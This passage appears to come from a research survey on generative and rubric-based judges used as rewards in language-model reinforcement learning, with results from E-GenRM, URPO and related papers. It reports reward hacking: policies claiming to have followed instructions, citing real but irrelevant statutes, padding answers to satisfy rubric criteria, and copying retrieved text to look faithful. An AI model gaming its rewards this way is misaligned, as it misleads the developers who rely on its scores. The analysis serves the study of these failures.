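Asking about all the criteria in one call seems to be the best tradeoff. It keeps 89% of the full method's advantage over DAPO with about a quarter of the tokens, though it still uses seven times as many tokens as DAPO.

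### Judges in companies' own training

Companies now use generative judges to train their own models. Xu and colleagues cite Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, as an early example. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding the Beam language model for staying faithful to long documents, often of more than 32,000 tokens. A judge checked whether the documents supported every claim in an answer. Because judges become less reliable as their input gets longer, the developers also added tasks whose rewards were based on SQL, a database language, and didn't require a judge.

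Alibaba's shopping site Taobao has tested a judge with real customers. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes weighted criteria for a shopping request, scores two answers on each criterion and adds up the scores. Its training data come from what customers did before and after each decision, including what they bought.

To discourage right verdicts for wrong reasons, the team did more than reward the judge for choosing the right answer. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the facts in its assessment of each criterion, and the reward was

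R = (reward for the right choice) + 0.25 · (average factual support)

With a smaller 9-billion-parameter judge, leaving out the factual part lowered accuracy at that stage of training from 73.19% to 70.24%.

The larger judge had a consistent accuracy of 82.57% on test cases that experts had labelled. A scalar Bradley–Terry model trained from the same Qwen3.5-27B on the same preferences reached 66.22%. The advantage was smaller when the judges served as rewards for a shopping assistant:

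| Training of the assistant | Judge | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.653 |
| DPO | Gemini 3.8 Flash, calibrated by experts | 0.686 |
| DPO | E-GenRM-27B | 0.705 |
| GRPO | Gemini 3.8 Flash, calibrated by experts | 0.715 |
| GRPO | E-GenRM-27B | 0.728 |

With GRPO, the general model already produced more than four-fifths of the improvement. In a 14-day trial on Taobao, the assistant trained with E-GenRM raised the rate of effective shopping help by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33. These gains are small, but they were measured with customers, so they can't just reflect one model learning to score well with another.

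Human readers have also confirmed gains in writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of answers from Qwen3-4B before and after training with rubric rewards. They preferred the trained model's answers 70.5% of the time.

### The most accurate judge may not give the best rewards

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change as the policy learns and may include kinds that no benchmark contains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines this in creative writing, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. The policies learned through online DPO, in which the judge picks the better of the policy's new answers and the policy is trained on that choice. Among judges that gave only a verdict, larger ones produced better policies, even when the judge was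 already bigger than the policy. But training a judge further for benchmark accuracy can stop making it a better reward.

The spread of a judge's verdicts is one factor in whether a model can learn from them. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used four checkers to reward a medical question-answering model for claims that the evidence supported. They found that whether the model could learn from a checker depended on the distribution of the checker's verdicts during training, not on its accuracy on a separate test.

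If a checker approves 98% of answers, it approves all eight answers in a group about 85% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. If it approves half, all eight get the same verdict less than 1% of the time. The first checker could still be very accurate if most of the answers are good. Xie and colleagues' larger classifiers had a similar weakness.

### How trained models exploit a judge

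Reinforcement learning makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including behaviour it rewards by mistake. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the proxy reward, the one used in training, while lowering the true reward. In a mild case, ReVeR's chat model learned to end answers by claiming that it had followed the instructions.

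A model can earn much more of an added reward while barely improving at its task. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) added a reward for citing authentic statutes when training a legal model. Under ordinary GRPO, this reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score on the legal task rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. An answer can cite a real statute that doesn't support its conclusion. The paper's own method drops the added reward once it stops helping, and the resulting model earned less of that reward but did better on the task.

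A particular weakness of rubrics is that many criteria test only whether something is present. For the question about boiling water, an answer could meet the criterion "names lower air pressure as the cause" by listing cold air, thin air, lower pressure and weaker gravity as causes. A perfectly accurate judge would have to mark the criterion as met, even though most of the list is wrong.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates this problem from ordinary judging errors. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three leading models from different families evaluate the answers. When the training judge was weak, much of the gain came from criteria it wrongly marked as met. A stronger judge reduced these errors but couldn't penalize faults that the rubric left out. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but those without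 it preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly in completeness and had become less accurate, concise and relevant.

A November 2026 study of retrieval-based generators, which answer questions from documents they look up, found a much larger loss. The trained policies scored 0.21 for accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Yet a judge without reference answers would have rated the copied text in their answers as highly faithful. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which presents a system for screening breaches of environmental law, points out that such ratings measure faithfulness against whatever the system retrieved, so an answer can repeat the wrong document and still pass.

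The researchers trained these policies on low-compute proxies for the judges' criteria, not on the judges themselves. The study is therefore strong evidence that a policy can satisfy a proxy for faithfulness and lose the ability to answer. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the full judge gives the rewards, because that judge might have penalized some of the copying.

A policy can also pick up a judge's mistakes without exploiting them in any obvious way. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran reinforcement learning 814 times on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer factual questions from memory or decline. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single false answer, the model memorized it for that question only. When a judge made mistakes about a whole type of question, the effect spread to new questions. One judge rejected 11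 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then declined 98% of new questions about such capitals.

Overall accuracy and the overall rate of declined questions did not reveal this loss, so a developer would have to check results for each type of question. Yue and Vance also found a surprisingly good substitute for the judge, which was to reward the model for giving the answer that was most common among its samples from before training. The model trained this way earned as much reward as one trained with the answer key, and it kept answering questions about former capitals. The method works for short factual answers that can be counted, but not for essays, because two essays are almost never the same.

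### One model as both policy and judge

A separate judge usually stays fixed while the policy improves, so the policy may eventually write answers that the judge can't assess. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, presented at the AAAI conference, train a single model to write answers and judge them. Each training batch can contain three kinds of task:

| Task | What the model does | Source of the reward |
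|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | Solves a problem | A check against the known answer |
| Preferences | Scores several answers in one prompt | Agreement with the known ranking |
| Open-ended requests | Writes eight answers, then scores them all in one prompt | The model's own scores |

For the preference task, the reward is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. With N answers, the model's scores s and the reference ranking g (higher is better), it is

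τ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ sign[(sᵢ − sⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)], over all pairs with i < j

Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and the model gives them scores of 8, 6 and 7. It orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the reward is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A pair with tied scores adds 0.

For an open-ended request, the model's scores serve directly as the rewards in GRPO. One call scores all eight answers, but the prompt has to hold them all. Lu and colleagues leave out open-ended requests for the first 100 steps to avoid learning from an untrained judge.

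The URPO paper compares its method with GRPO guided by a separate generative reward model that had learned the same scoring format. The Llama model in this comparison had extra training on reasoning because reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B was unstable and its performance collapsed.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Maths average, separate judge | Maths average, URPO |
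|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO did better on AlpacaEval with all three models. GPT-4o judged that test and wasn't used in training, so these gains can't come from a model fitting its answers to the judge it trained with. The maths results are less consistent. Lu and colleagues highlight a 36% relative improvement with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, a maths competition, from 12.08 to 16.46. With eight attempts at each of 60 problems, that means 79 correct attempts instead of 58. With Qwen3-8B, URPO scored slightly lower on AIME than the separate judge did, at 21.25 compared with 22.50.

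Lu and colleagues also say that the model becomes a better judge than the one it replaces, scoring 85.15 on RewardBench compared with 83.55. The 85.15 comes from a version trained only on preferences and reasoning problems, which never rewarded its own open-ended answers and scored 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The paper gives no RewardBench score for the version that reached 44.84. The result suggests that practice at reasoning improves judging, but it doesn't show that writing and judging improve each other in the full system.

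The added risk is that errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose the model slightly overrates confident answers. It then rewards itself for writing them, and each update also changes the weights it uses to judge, so this bias could grow. A separate, frozen judge also makes errors, but they stay the same during training, and a developer can study them beforehand.

Human preference data are the main safeguard against this kind of self-induced reward hacking, which is partly why Lu and colleagues include them. Without them, the model learned from its own judgments alone and scored only 62.39 on RewardBench, not far above the 57.22 of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

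The safeguard has limits, because those preferences concern answers that other models wrote earlier. If training leads the policy to produce a new kind of bad answer, no human label covers it. Lu and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty would have slowed such a drift. A developer who uses this method could have an independent judge score samples throughout training, and stop training if the judge's scores fall while the model's scores for its own answers keep rising.
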